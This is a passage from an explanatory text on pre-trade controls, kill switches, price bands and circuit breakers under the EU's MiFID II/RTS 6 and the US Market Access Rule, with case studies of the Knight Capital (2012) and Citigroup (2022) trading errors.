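Suppose a client asks the Amsterdam broker to sell 60,000 shares that last traded at €20.00. The program divides the order into 60 slices of 1,000 shares and offers the first slice at €19.90 or better.

| Control | Invented limit | First slice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last price: €19.40 to €20.60 | €19.90 | Passes |
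| Maximum order value | €50,000 | €19,900 | Passes |
| Maximum order volume | 2,000 shares | 1,000 shares | Passes |
| Message limit | 50 messages a second | First message this second | Passes |
| Execution throttle | 80 slices | First slice | Passes |

The slice goes to the exchange. If a misplaced decimal point had turned the price into €1.99, the collar would have blocked the order. Without the collar, the exchange would have filled the order at the best bids first, but the order could then have used up every bid down to €1.99. If the program had offered 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, both the volume limit and the value limit would have stopped the order.

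A collar around the last price moves with that price, so it can miss a large fall made up of small steps. Ten trades, each 3% below the one before, lower the price by about 26% without breaching the collar. RTS 6 therefore requires collars that work over a period of time as well as on single orders.

The firm must also set limits on its market and credit risk that take account of its capital and its experience with algorithms. It must block orders that risk breaching them, and adjust the limits as prices and liquidity change. An order that would hardly move the price in the morning may be too large in the afternoon if most of the bids have disappeared, as they did in May 2010.

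RTS 6 leaves firms to set the numerical limits. ESMA expects them to base the limits on data, record their reasons and count how often each control triggers. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the limits together. Traders know the market, but they have a reason to prefer loose limits, because they lose business when a limit blocks a legitimate order.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

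A hard block stops an order that breaches a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then send the order anyway. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks and strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds. The briefing does not bind firms or national regulators, but it shows how supervisors are likely to interpret the rules.

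Suppose the Amsterdam broker sets a soft block at 75,000 shares for a client's whole order and a hard block at 100,000. A trader who enters an order for 90,000 sees a warning and can continue, but the hard block stops an order for 600,000. ESMA recommends that continuing past a warning take some effort, such as typing the quantity again, because traders can easily click through a warning without reading it.

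ESMA adds that a check is not a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even if it temporarily stops the order. Traders also may not get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Firms had interpreted these requirements differently. In 2024, national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU. The review followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which began after a Citigroup trader had overridden warnings. Most firms had such controls, but they ran them in different ways and not always robustly.

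RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that a hard block has stopped, in exceptional circumstances and for one specific trade, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorizes it. A hard block is therefore meant to take the decision away from the person who wants to trade. How well it does this depends on how independent the person authorizing the order is.

### Limits on the whole order

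The controls in the table apply to single slices of an order. Traders call the client's original order the parent order and the slices child orders. ESMA says it is not enough for a firm to limit only the size of child orders, because a faulty parent order can produce child orders that look normal.

Suppose someone types 600,000 shares instead of 60,000. The program splits the order into 600 slices of 1,000 shares, each within the limits on price, value and volume. The throttle would stop the program after 80 slices, but by then it would have sold 80,000 shares. A limit of 100,000 shares on the parent order blocks the order before the program sends its first slice.

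A running total catches a different fault. Suppose the parent order is correct, but the program fails to register its own sales and keeps sending slices, one every ten seconds. The parent limit does not stop it, because 60,000 shares is an acceptable size, and neither does the message limit, because six orders a minute is too few to breach it. If the program adds up the slices and compares the total with the parent order, it stops at 60,000. Without that check it would again run on to 80,000, selling 20,000 more shares than the client ordered. The running total would not have caught the typing error, because it would have compared the slices with the mistaken figure of 600,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to use all three checks, on the parent, on each child and on the total.

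In May 2010, the mutual fund's program split the sale of 75,000 E-minis into smaller orders. A size limit on the parent order might well have stopped the sale at the start. But the seller intended to sell that many contracts, so someone would have had to decide whether to make an exception, and that person might have agreed. A size limit can automatically block an order entered by mistake, but a person still has to decide whether to allow a large order that is intentional.

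### Bought software and clients' algorithms

Many firms buy or outsource their trading software. RTS 6 makes them fully responsible for that software and requires them to have enough knowledge and documentation of it to meet their duties. ESMA adds that a firm must be able to monitor and stop the program without the vendor's consent. A vendor can agree by contract to meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself, but the firm still answers to the regulator if the vendor fails. The firm should also help set the limits in the vendor's system so that they reflect its own appetite for risk.

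When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm counts as trading by algorithm and must comply with RTS 6, even if it had no part in writing the program. If both firms trade by algorithm, both must comply.

Direct electronic access raises a similar problem, since the program belongs to the client. Article 17 makes the broker responsible for its clients' compliance and prohibits such access unless the broker has suitable controls. Before accepting a client, the broker must examine the client's strategies, systems, finances and any available disciplinary record. It must then reassess the client's systems and controls every year. All the client's orders must pass through pre-trade controls that only the broker can change, even if the client runs its own checks.

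An authorized EU investment firm that trades through a broker in this way also has its own duties under RTS 6, and its own regulator supervises it. If the client is, say, a Chicago fund outside the scope of MiFID II, the broker alone is responsible for ensuring that the fund's trading complies. A regulator in Amsterdam can easily enforce European rules against the broker but would struggle to do so against the fund.

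### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, which is a venue that matches orders without being a registered exchange. It also covers those that give clients such access. Both groups must maintain controls and supervisory procedures for the risks this access creates. The rule ended "naked access", a practice in which some brokers let clients send orders under the broker's identity without checking them at all.

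The financial checks require a broker to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit threshold for the client or a capital threshold for the broker itself. If a broker allows a hedge fund $10 million and the fund already has $9.4 million in orders, it must reject a new order for $1 million. To catch errors, the broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

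The broker must also run legal checks. Nasdaq's copy of the rule, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, defines the requirements as all federal securities laws and all rules of self-regulatory organizations, such as exchanges, that apply to market access. If the law bars a client from trading a certain share, for example, the broker must block the order. Only people and accounts the broker has authorized may use its trading systems.

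The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". A client may run its own checks, but it may not set or switch off the broker's. According to the National Law Review's summary of the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers may use risk tools from independent third parties. They may also hand specific legal checks to a client by contract, but only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. For instance, a client broker may know whether the final investor owns the shares being sold. The broker that provides the access must keep the credit, capital and error checks.

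At least once a year, the broker reviews whether its controls work, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision, says firms' periodic tests of their controls are the basis for this certification (FINRA's *Market Access Rule*). The European equivalent is senior management's approval of the validation report. Because the American certificate names one person, that person cannot easily claim later that someone else was responsible for the controls.

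The Market Access Rule does not require anyone to test the algorithm behind the orders. FINRA partly fills this gap by publishing guidance on how firms should supervise algorithmic strategies and by requiring the people mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying them to register and pass an exam. But the guidance does not have the force of a rule, and neither measure is equivalent to the sequence of tests in RTS 6.

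| | EU: MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 | US: Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, and firms that provide direct electronic access | Broker-dealers that have market access or provide it |
| Which orders | Algorithmic orders and clients' direct-access orders, in all financial instruments, including futures | Orders in securities, whether a person or a program created them |
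| What the firm checks | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated execution, market and credit risk | Credit and capital thresholds, price, size, duplicates, legal restrictions |
| Is the algorithm itself tested? | Yes, before deployment and after material changes | No; FINRA gives guidance on testing |
| Who answers for third-party software | The firm that uses it | The broker, which must keep control of its checks |
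| Who answers for clients with direct access | The provider, together with the client if the client is itself an EU investment firm | The broker that provides the access |
| Annual review | Self-assessment and validation report, approved by senior management | Review of the controls, with certification by the chief executive |

The American rule has the advantage of applying regardless of how an order arose. A person who types an extra zero can do the same damage as a faulty program, and the broker must check both orders. In Europe, firms do not have to apply Article 15 to their manual trading. ESMA says firms must still take reasonable steps against erroneous orders under more general rules, and encourages them to follow Article 15 as well.

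But the American Market Access Rule covers only securities, so it does not apply to the E-mini, the S&P 500 future in which the flash crash began. A broker must follow the rule when it sells the shares in the index but not when it sells a future on the index.

The two approaches also catch different faults. Checks on each order before it is sent work even if nobody understands the program, because they apply only to its output. But they miss harm caused by many individually acceptable orders, such as a series of modest sales made while buyers are disappearing. Testing can reveal that behavior if the testers include the right conditions. Either approach alone would miss a lot, so European law is right to require both.

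### Current status of the rules

The core of both regimes is still in force. EU lawmakers have amended Article 17 to require that the capacity and resilience of a firm's trading systems meet the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer risks in the financial sector (text reproduced by Better Regulation). In October 2026 ESMA revised or withdrew some of its published answers on MiFID II market structure that it considered outdated, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026). Those answers are guidance, so the changes do not alter Article 17 or RTS 6.

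When Britain left the EU, it kept RTS 6 in its own law because RTS 6 is a regulation. MiFID II is a directive and was not kept, but the British rules that put its Article 17 into effect remain in force. They are in the FCA's Handbook and the PRA Rulebook, which the Prudential Regulation Authority issues for the banks and other firms it supervises. The FCA has proposed removing short-selling flags from the order records that UK RTS 6 requires, with comments due by November 6, 2026 (National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*). This would simplify record-keeping without changing the rules on testing and pre-trade controls. The FCA's review of ten firms created no new duties, although the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys expects continued scrutiny of firms' algorithms (Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*).

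In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the US trade-through rule, which generally prevents a venue from executing an order in a share at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) invited comments until August 17. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the proposal includes a conforming amendment to the Market Access Rule. The amendment should not affect the credit thresholds, the error checks or the chief executive's certificate, because the Market Access Rule refers to the trade-through rule in an exemption for brokers that merely route orders between venues on an exchange's behalf.

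## How is a running algorithm, or a whole market, stopped?

A program can pass every test and still go wrong once it is trading. The firm running it can then cancel its orders and shut it down, and the exchange can cut the firm off. If neither acts in time, trading in a share or in the whole market pauses automatically once prices move far enough. Firms and exchanges often rely on people to trigger their shutoffs, and a fast program can do most of its damage before anyone reads the alert.

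### Monitoring by the trader and by someone independent

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its algorithms in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent control function, such as risk management, must monitor it. The trader knows best what the algorithm should be doing but may hesitate to stop it while it is making money.

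According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk is not independent of the traders on that desk. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the power and the tools to challenge a trader. An outside company can qualify if it does not answer to the trader.

The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of an event such as an unexpected burst of orders. It must also warn staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to cause alerts as well, since a trader who keeps clicking through warnings may be making a mistake. Staff can then stop the algorithm in one instrument, for one client or everywhere, or use the kill switch. ESMA expects firms to write down in advance what staff should do in various scenarios.

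The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must act "as soon as possible", and the European Commission's recitals to RTS 6 soften this requirement by allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. RTS 6 also requires that regulators and exchanges can reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures.

The firm must also compare its trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and the firms that clear its trades, in real time if they supply the data in real time. This can reveal faults that don't appear in the program's records. For example, if a program fails to record its sales, its log will show shares still to sell even though the exchange's records show that it has already sold too many.

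### What a kill switch cancels

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. This includes orders from clients who trade through the firm.

The firm must know which algorithm sent each order, and which trader, desk or client is responsible for it. Suppose the Amsterdam broker runs 40 algorithms and one malfunctions. If the broker can identify that algorithm's orders, it can cancel them and let the other 39 continue. Otherwise, it has to cancel everything or search for the faulty algorithm while the fault continues. Canceling everything is also risky, because a firm that has just bought shares and is waiting to sell futures as a hedge would keep the shares but lose the futures order.

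A kill switch cancels unfilled orders but does not undo trades. Suppose a broker's program that should have bought 1,000 shares at €20 has ordered 50,000, and sellers have already filled 40,000. The switch cancels the remaining 10,000. The broker still owns the 40,000 shares, worth €800,000, and loses €40,000 for every euro the price falls. If it sells them all at once, it may push the price down. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. They must test these plans every year.

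Canceling a program's orders also does not stop it from sending new ones. The program may replace the canceled orders, so it is safer to block new orders before canceling the old ones. RTS 6 deals with shutting down the program separately, in Article 14.

### How much exposure can build up before the stop

Let *q* be the value of the largest order that the firm's controls let through, *r* the greatest number of orders it can send per second, and *d* the delay in seconds between the start of a fault and the moment the orders stop. The program can send at most *rd* orders in that time, so the firm's exposure *E* from the fault satisfies:

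*E* ≤ *q* × *r* × *d*

If the firm also has a cumulative limit *C*, such as a running total, the exposure cannot exceed the smaller of the two amounts:

*E* ≤ min(*C*, *qrd*)

The delay includes the time it takes to raise the alert, notice it, work out what has happened, decide what to do and cancel the orders.

The Amsterdam broker from the last section limits each order to 2,000 shares and sends at most 50 messages a second. At €20 a share, a program that sends the largest orders allowed at the fastest rate allowed adds €2 million of exposure every second. The table compares four ways of stopping it. The figures for the last one are based on a total client order of 60,000 shares.

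| What stops the program | Delay | Orders sent | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses the kill switch after a minute | 60 seconds | 3,000 | €120 million |
| The system stops itself when the alert appears | 5 seconds | 250 | €10 million |
| An execution throttle set at 80 orders | 1.6 seconds | 80 | €3.2 million |
| A running total set at 60,000 shares | 0.6 seconds | 30 | €1.2 million |

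To match the running total, a person would have to stop the program within 0.6 seconds. Better training would not make this possible, because the alert may not appear for five seconds, and even a minute is quick for someone who has to rule out a false alarm. The firm has to lower the size or rate of its orders, or install a limit that works without a person.

A person with a kill switch is adequate for a slow program. If the same program sent one order every ten seconds, it would build up at most €240,000 in a minute. People are still needed at high speed, because a program can behave badly while staying within every numerical limit.

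The formula gives an upper bound on exposure, because an order executes only if someone takes the other side, and a price collar may block many of the orders. The loss can also be much smaller than the exposure. If the broker sold €120 million of shares by mistake and bought them back at prices 2% higher, it would lose €2.4 million.

The bound can also be too low if the firm applies its limits carelessly. Thirty algorithms with a €1.2 million limit each can together build up €36 million unless the firm as a whole also has a limit. A running total that updates only once a second could let through another 50 orders, worth €2 million. This is why RTS 6 requires firms to count every order toward their pre-trade limits immediately.

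### When the exchange cuts off a member

In the EU, a separate set of rules, RTS 7, covers exchanges and other trading venues. The text on EUR-Lex requires each venue to limit how many orders per second a member can send and to apply its own price collars and order-size limits. Both the firm and the venue therefore check for faulty orders.

A venue must also be able to suspend a member's access, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or the member's clearing firm. The clearing firm has good reason to ask because it may have to pay if the member cannot.

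RTS 7 gives exchanges a kill switch too, for use in three situations:

- the member asks for it because a technical problem prevents it from deleting its own orders
- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders
- the exchange or the regulator has suspended the member

An exchange that merely distrusts a member's orders would normally suspend the member before canceling the orders. The exchange's kill switch is most useful as a backup, since the fault that causes the bad orders may also disable the member's own switch. Many exchanges also cancel a member's orders automatically when its connection fails, and RTS 7 requires members to test this function.

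An exchange can cancel only the orders in its own book. If a broker's program is trading on four venues, each venue has to cancel the program's orders separately.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule places the main duty on brokers, and exchanges have written their own kill-switch rules. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, will cancel a member's open orders, block new ones or both if the member or its clearing firm asks. They can also set limits that trigger these actions automatically. Members mostly choose whether to use such tools, so the protection is less uniform than in Europe.

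### Limit up–limit down for single shares

Kill switches help only when someone knows whose orders are causing the trouble. The American limit up–limit down (LULD) plan restricts the price at which a share can trade, whoever sent the order. Exchanges proposed it in April 2011 to replace the pilot circuit breakers introduced after the flash crash, according to a notice on GovInfo. The pilot paused trading in a share after its price had moved 10% within five minutes, so at least one trade at a bad price had to happen first, whereas LULD prevents that trade.

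As the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains, the plan works in four steps during regular trading hours:

1. *Reference price.* A central data processor calculates the average price of the share's trades over the past five minutes. It replaces the old reference price after 30 seconds, but only if the new one differs by at least 1%.
2. *Price band.* The processor sets a lower and an upper limit around the reference price. Trades outside these limits are not allowed.
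3. *Limit state.* If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the highest bid rises to the upper limit, the share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues within the band.
4. *Pause.* If traders do not fill or cancel all the orders at the limit within those 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five.

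With reference price *R* and percentage *p*, the band is:

lower limit = *R* × (1 − *p*)  and  upper limit = *R* × (1 + *p*)

The percentage depends on the previous day's closing price and the share's tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the broader Russell 1000 index, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Most other shares are in Tier 2.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
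|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or less.

Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $40, so its band runs from $38 to $42. A faulty program starts selling and uses up every bid down to $38. The next bid is $37.50, but nobody can trade against it because it is outside the band. The program then offers 20,000 shares at $38, and the limit state begins. If buyers take all 20,000 within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes. If they take only 12,000 and the rest stay on offer, trading in the share pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to find the fault and buyers time to return.

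Accenture's share price fell from near $40 to one cent in May 2010. With a band of this kind, the first trades after the bids ran out could not have been far below $38.

Trading in a share can also stall without triggering an automatic pause. This happens when the highest bid is below the band and the lowest offer is still inside it, which the plan calls a straddle state. The main exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal (LULD Operating Committee).

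There were 97,195 limit states in 2025. Other traders usually cleared the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, but about 11% of limit states led to a pause. That made 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day, most of them in Tier 2 shares. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

LULD is much weaker against a steady slide, because the reference price follows the market down. Suppose the $40 share loses 1% a minute. A five-minute average lags the current price by about two and a half minutes, and the 1% updating rule can add roughly another minute, so the share trades at most about 3.5% below its reference price and never reaches the 5% limit. After half an hour it has lost about a quarter of its value without triggering a pause.

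The percentages were set partly in haste. Jarkowski (2023), in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, a filing on behalf of the exchanges, explained that the original pilot had separated heavily traded funds from thinly traded ones without time for a proper study. Data from 2021 showed that unleveraged funds in Tier 2 were on average slightly less volatile than the company shares in Tier 1, which has the narrower band. The exchanges proposed moving nearly all funds to Tier 1, but many were still in Tier 2 in 2025.

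Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) does not yet apply at night, and some US exchanges plan to open for 23 hours a day. In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which it expects to start on December 6 (SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026)). For most shares, the lower limit will be 20% below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit will be 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closed at $40 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. was $42, it could trade between $32 and $50.40 that night. Reaching a limit will not trigger a pause, but the main exchange can stop trading in the share for the rest of the night.

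### European volatility interruptions

European exchanges halt trading in single shares with volatility interruptions. Typically, the exchange stops matching orders continuously, collects new ones for a few minutes and then holds an auction at a single price. Many exchanges measure price moves against two reference prices. The dynamic one is usually the last trade price, and the static one is often the last auction price.

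Suppose a share opened at €50, and the exchange allows moves of 3% from the last trade and 8% from the opening auction. If the last trade was at €49.50, an order that would trade at €47.50 triggers an interruption because it is 4% lower. If the price instead slips a few cents at a time, no single trade breaches the 3% limit. But a fall below €46 still breaches the static 8% limit and triggers an interruption, whereas this kind of slide may not trigger LULD.

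In the United States, every exchange applies the same published percentage thresholds. MiFID II lets each European exchange choose its own, as long as they suit the asset's liquidity, the market's design and the types of users. RTS 7 also lets exchanges keep the exact thresholds secret. Secrecy makes it harder to deliberately push a price to a threshold, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

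An LULD pause applies to all trading venues, but in Europe, a halt on a share's main exchange leads regulators to consider whether other venues should stop too, so trading may continue elsewhere in the meantime. A halt on only one exchange can push orders to venues with fewer buyers, as the New York Stock Exchange's slower trading did in May 2010.

EU lawmakers tightened these rules after the 2022 energy crisis. Exchanges must now be able to halt trading in an emergency as well as after a sharp price move. They must also publish the circumstances of a halt and the principles behind their thresholds. If an exchange fails to act when trading becomes disorderly, its regulator can intervene.

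ESMA drafted more detailed requirements, called RTS 7a. In its consultation, it proposed that exchanges have both static and dynamic limits unless they can show that one is enough. Under the final draft, exchanges can use trading halts, price collars or other mechanisms (CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*). They must take account of an instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, but can set their method for a whole asset class, and ESMA suggests basing changes on statistical evidence where possible (The Trade's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025)). ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission in April 2025, but RTS 7 was still in force in September 2026.

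### Market-wide circuit breakers

If all shares fall together but slowly enough, LULD may pause none of them. The US market-wide circuit breakers cover that case. Regulators approved the current version in 2012, and it depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All shares halt for 15 minutes | No halt |
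| 13% | All shares halt for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000, the halt levels for the next day are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7% and 13% levels can each cause only one halt a day, so after a halt at 7%, trading does not halt again unless the index is down 13%. CME stops E-mini trading during these halts, which prevents the selling from moving into those futures.

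The current circuit breakers, unlike the old ones, would have stopped trading on May 6, 2010, when the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest. But the halt would have come late, because most of the damage happened in the few minutes before and after the index passed the 7% level. By 3:00, about when trading would have resumed, the index had recovered to a loss of about 5% without any halt. The halt would mainly have helped people who sold individual shares at absurd prices in between, and LULD now protects such sellers more directly.

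### Canceling trades afterward

When the other safeguards fail, an exchange can cancel completed trades. After the flash crash, the exchanges chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades after the market had closed, so nobody trading that afternoon could know which trades would stand. The pilot rules of September 2010 set thresholds for "clearly erroneous" trades in advance. When a problem affected only a few stocks, an exchange could cancel trades that were at least 10% away from the reference price for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. When it affected more than 20 stocks, the threshold was 30%.

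The 30% threshold would have helped the investor who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 in May 2010. Price bands now prevent most such trades during the day. At night, when trading is thinner, Nasdaq plans to apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades as well (FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours* (2026)).

MiFID II also requires exchanges to be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases. RTS 7 sets no percentages, but exchanges must publish their cancellation policies, including the timing, the procedure and how they resolve disputes.

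Cancelling trades can hurt traders who did nothing wrong. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $27 because of another firm's error. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $27 and sells them at $36 a few minutes later, for a profit of $9,000. If the exchange applies a 30% threshold, it cancels the purchase but not the sale. The trader has then sold 1,000 shares without owning them and, if the price is back at $40, must pay $4,000 more for them than the sale brought in. Traders who fear this outcome may stay out of a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

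## Why did the controls fail at Knight Capital and Citigroup?

In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs kept sending orders for about 45 minutes. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Both firms were already subject to rules on trading controls and had many of the required controls in place.

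### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the accident to a router function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

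The old function, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight abandoned it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the parent order was complete if anyone activated it.

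In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders. Its new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required such a check.

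The new code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it, so more testing of it would probably not have helped. The eighth server still had Power Peg, which the flag now activated.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff with the error message "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

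Knight had also received 212 parent orders before the open, which it meant to send to the opening auction. Power Peg handled these orders and kept sending child orders for each one even after exchanges had filled the parent order. This led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

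Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once.

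Knight left the router connected while its technology staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible way to repair software, but here it left Power Peg as the only code the flag could activate, so those servers began to send unwanted orders too.

| Control at Knight | Condition on August 1, 2012 | Result |
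|---|---|---|
| Second check of new installations | Missing | Nobody noticed the eighth server |
| Automatic error emails | Working, but not set up as alerts | Nobody acted on 97 emails |
| Running total of shares traded | Disconnected from Power Peg since 2005 | The server did not stop when an order was complete |
| Error checks before orders reached the router | Working | They could not catch a fault inside the router |
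| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | Missing | Millions of extra orders passed |
| Price cap 9.5% from the best market price | Working, but did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction | The 212 orders were exempt |
| $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Not linked to the order system | The position grew to billions |
| Capital limit for the whole firm that blocks orders | Missing | The router kept trading |
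| Screen showing the firm's positions | Working, but slow when busy, with no alerts and no limits displayed | Staff saw the position but not its source |
| Written plan for such incidents | Missing | The router stayed connected during the search |

The missing capital limit clearly breached the Market Access Rule, which had applied to Knight since 2011. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

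Knight had also missed a more direct warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate real quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The chief executive's annual certificate didn't help either, because it could not reveal a gap that nobody below him had looked for. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the firm was compliant. Eight senior employees had signed statements to him with a similar mistake.

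The SEC also found that Knight had breached the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access, because it lacked adequate procedures for installing new code or dealing with old code. The rule's specific requirements don't cover software development, so the SEC's reading of the general duty brings American law somewhat closer to RTS 6.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times the penalty. It nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year Knight's parent company merged with a rival, GETCO.

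### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup error, and each published its findings. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the morning it happened, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before it.

On a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to hedge part of the resulting position by selling $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that would have calculated the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system, PTE, directly. PTE had one field for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

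The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's price. The price feed was not working that morning, so PTE used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, a mix of hard and soft blocks, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the full list. The soft block on the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it stated only that PTE could not calculate the total because market data was missing.

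Hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window then showed what was left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven of them, worth $7 billion, because data was missing or the market was closed for the holiday. The other 284 went to an algorithm that spreads each order over the day in line with the share's usual trading volume. As they began to trade, CitiSmart suspended 242 of them, mostly because they were generating messages too quickly.

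At 9:07 the trader checked a risk system, which should have shown a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a fast-growing $800 million position that would gain if they fell. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended, and 42 orders worth $24.6 billion could still trade.

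Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Regulators often call this the Nordic flash crash because the Swedish market fell especially hard, according to FStech's *Citigroup fined by German regulator for 2022 ‘fat fingers’ trading error*. The main hard block may have contributed to this uneven effect. It stopped single orders above $2 billion (less than half a percent of the basket), so it mainly removed the largest companies in the index and let through huge sell orders for smaller ones.

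Two teams were supposed to notice such an error as it happened. The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave, and its replacement did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Instead, it called trading desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. The independent monitoring team had a filter that hid 226 of the 234 suspension alerts sent to it. This team emailed the replacement team 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

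| Control at Citigroup | Setting on May 2, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped $248 billion, but the value limit was too high |
| Hard block on the whole basket | Missing in Europe; $4 billion in New York | Would have stopped everything |
| Hard block based on a share's average daily volume | Missing for orders sent to CitiSmart's algorithms; 95% for orders that bypassed them | Would have stopped everything |
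| Soft blocks | $50 million per order, $100 million per basket, 30% of average daily volume | The trader overrode them all |
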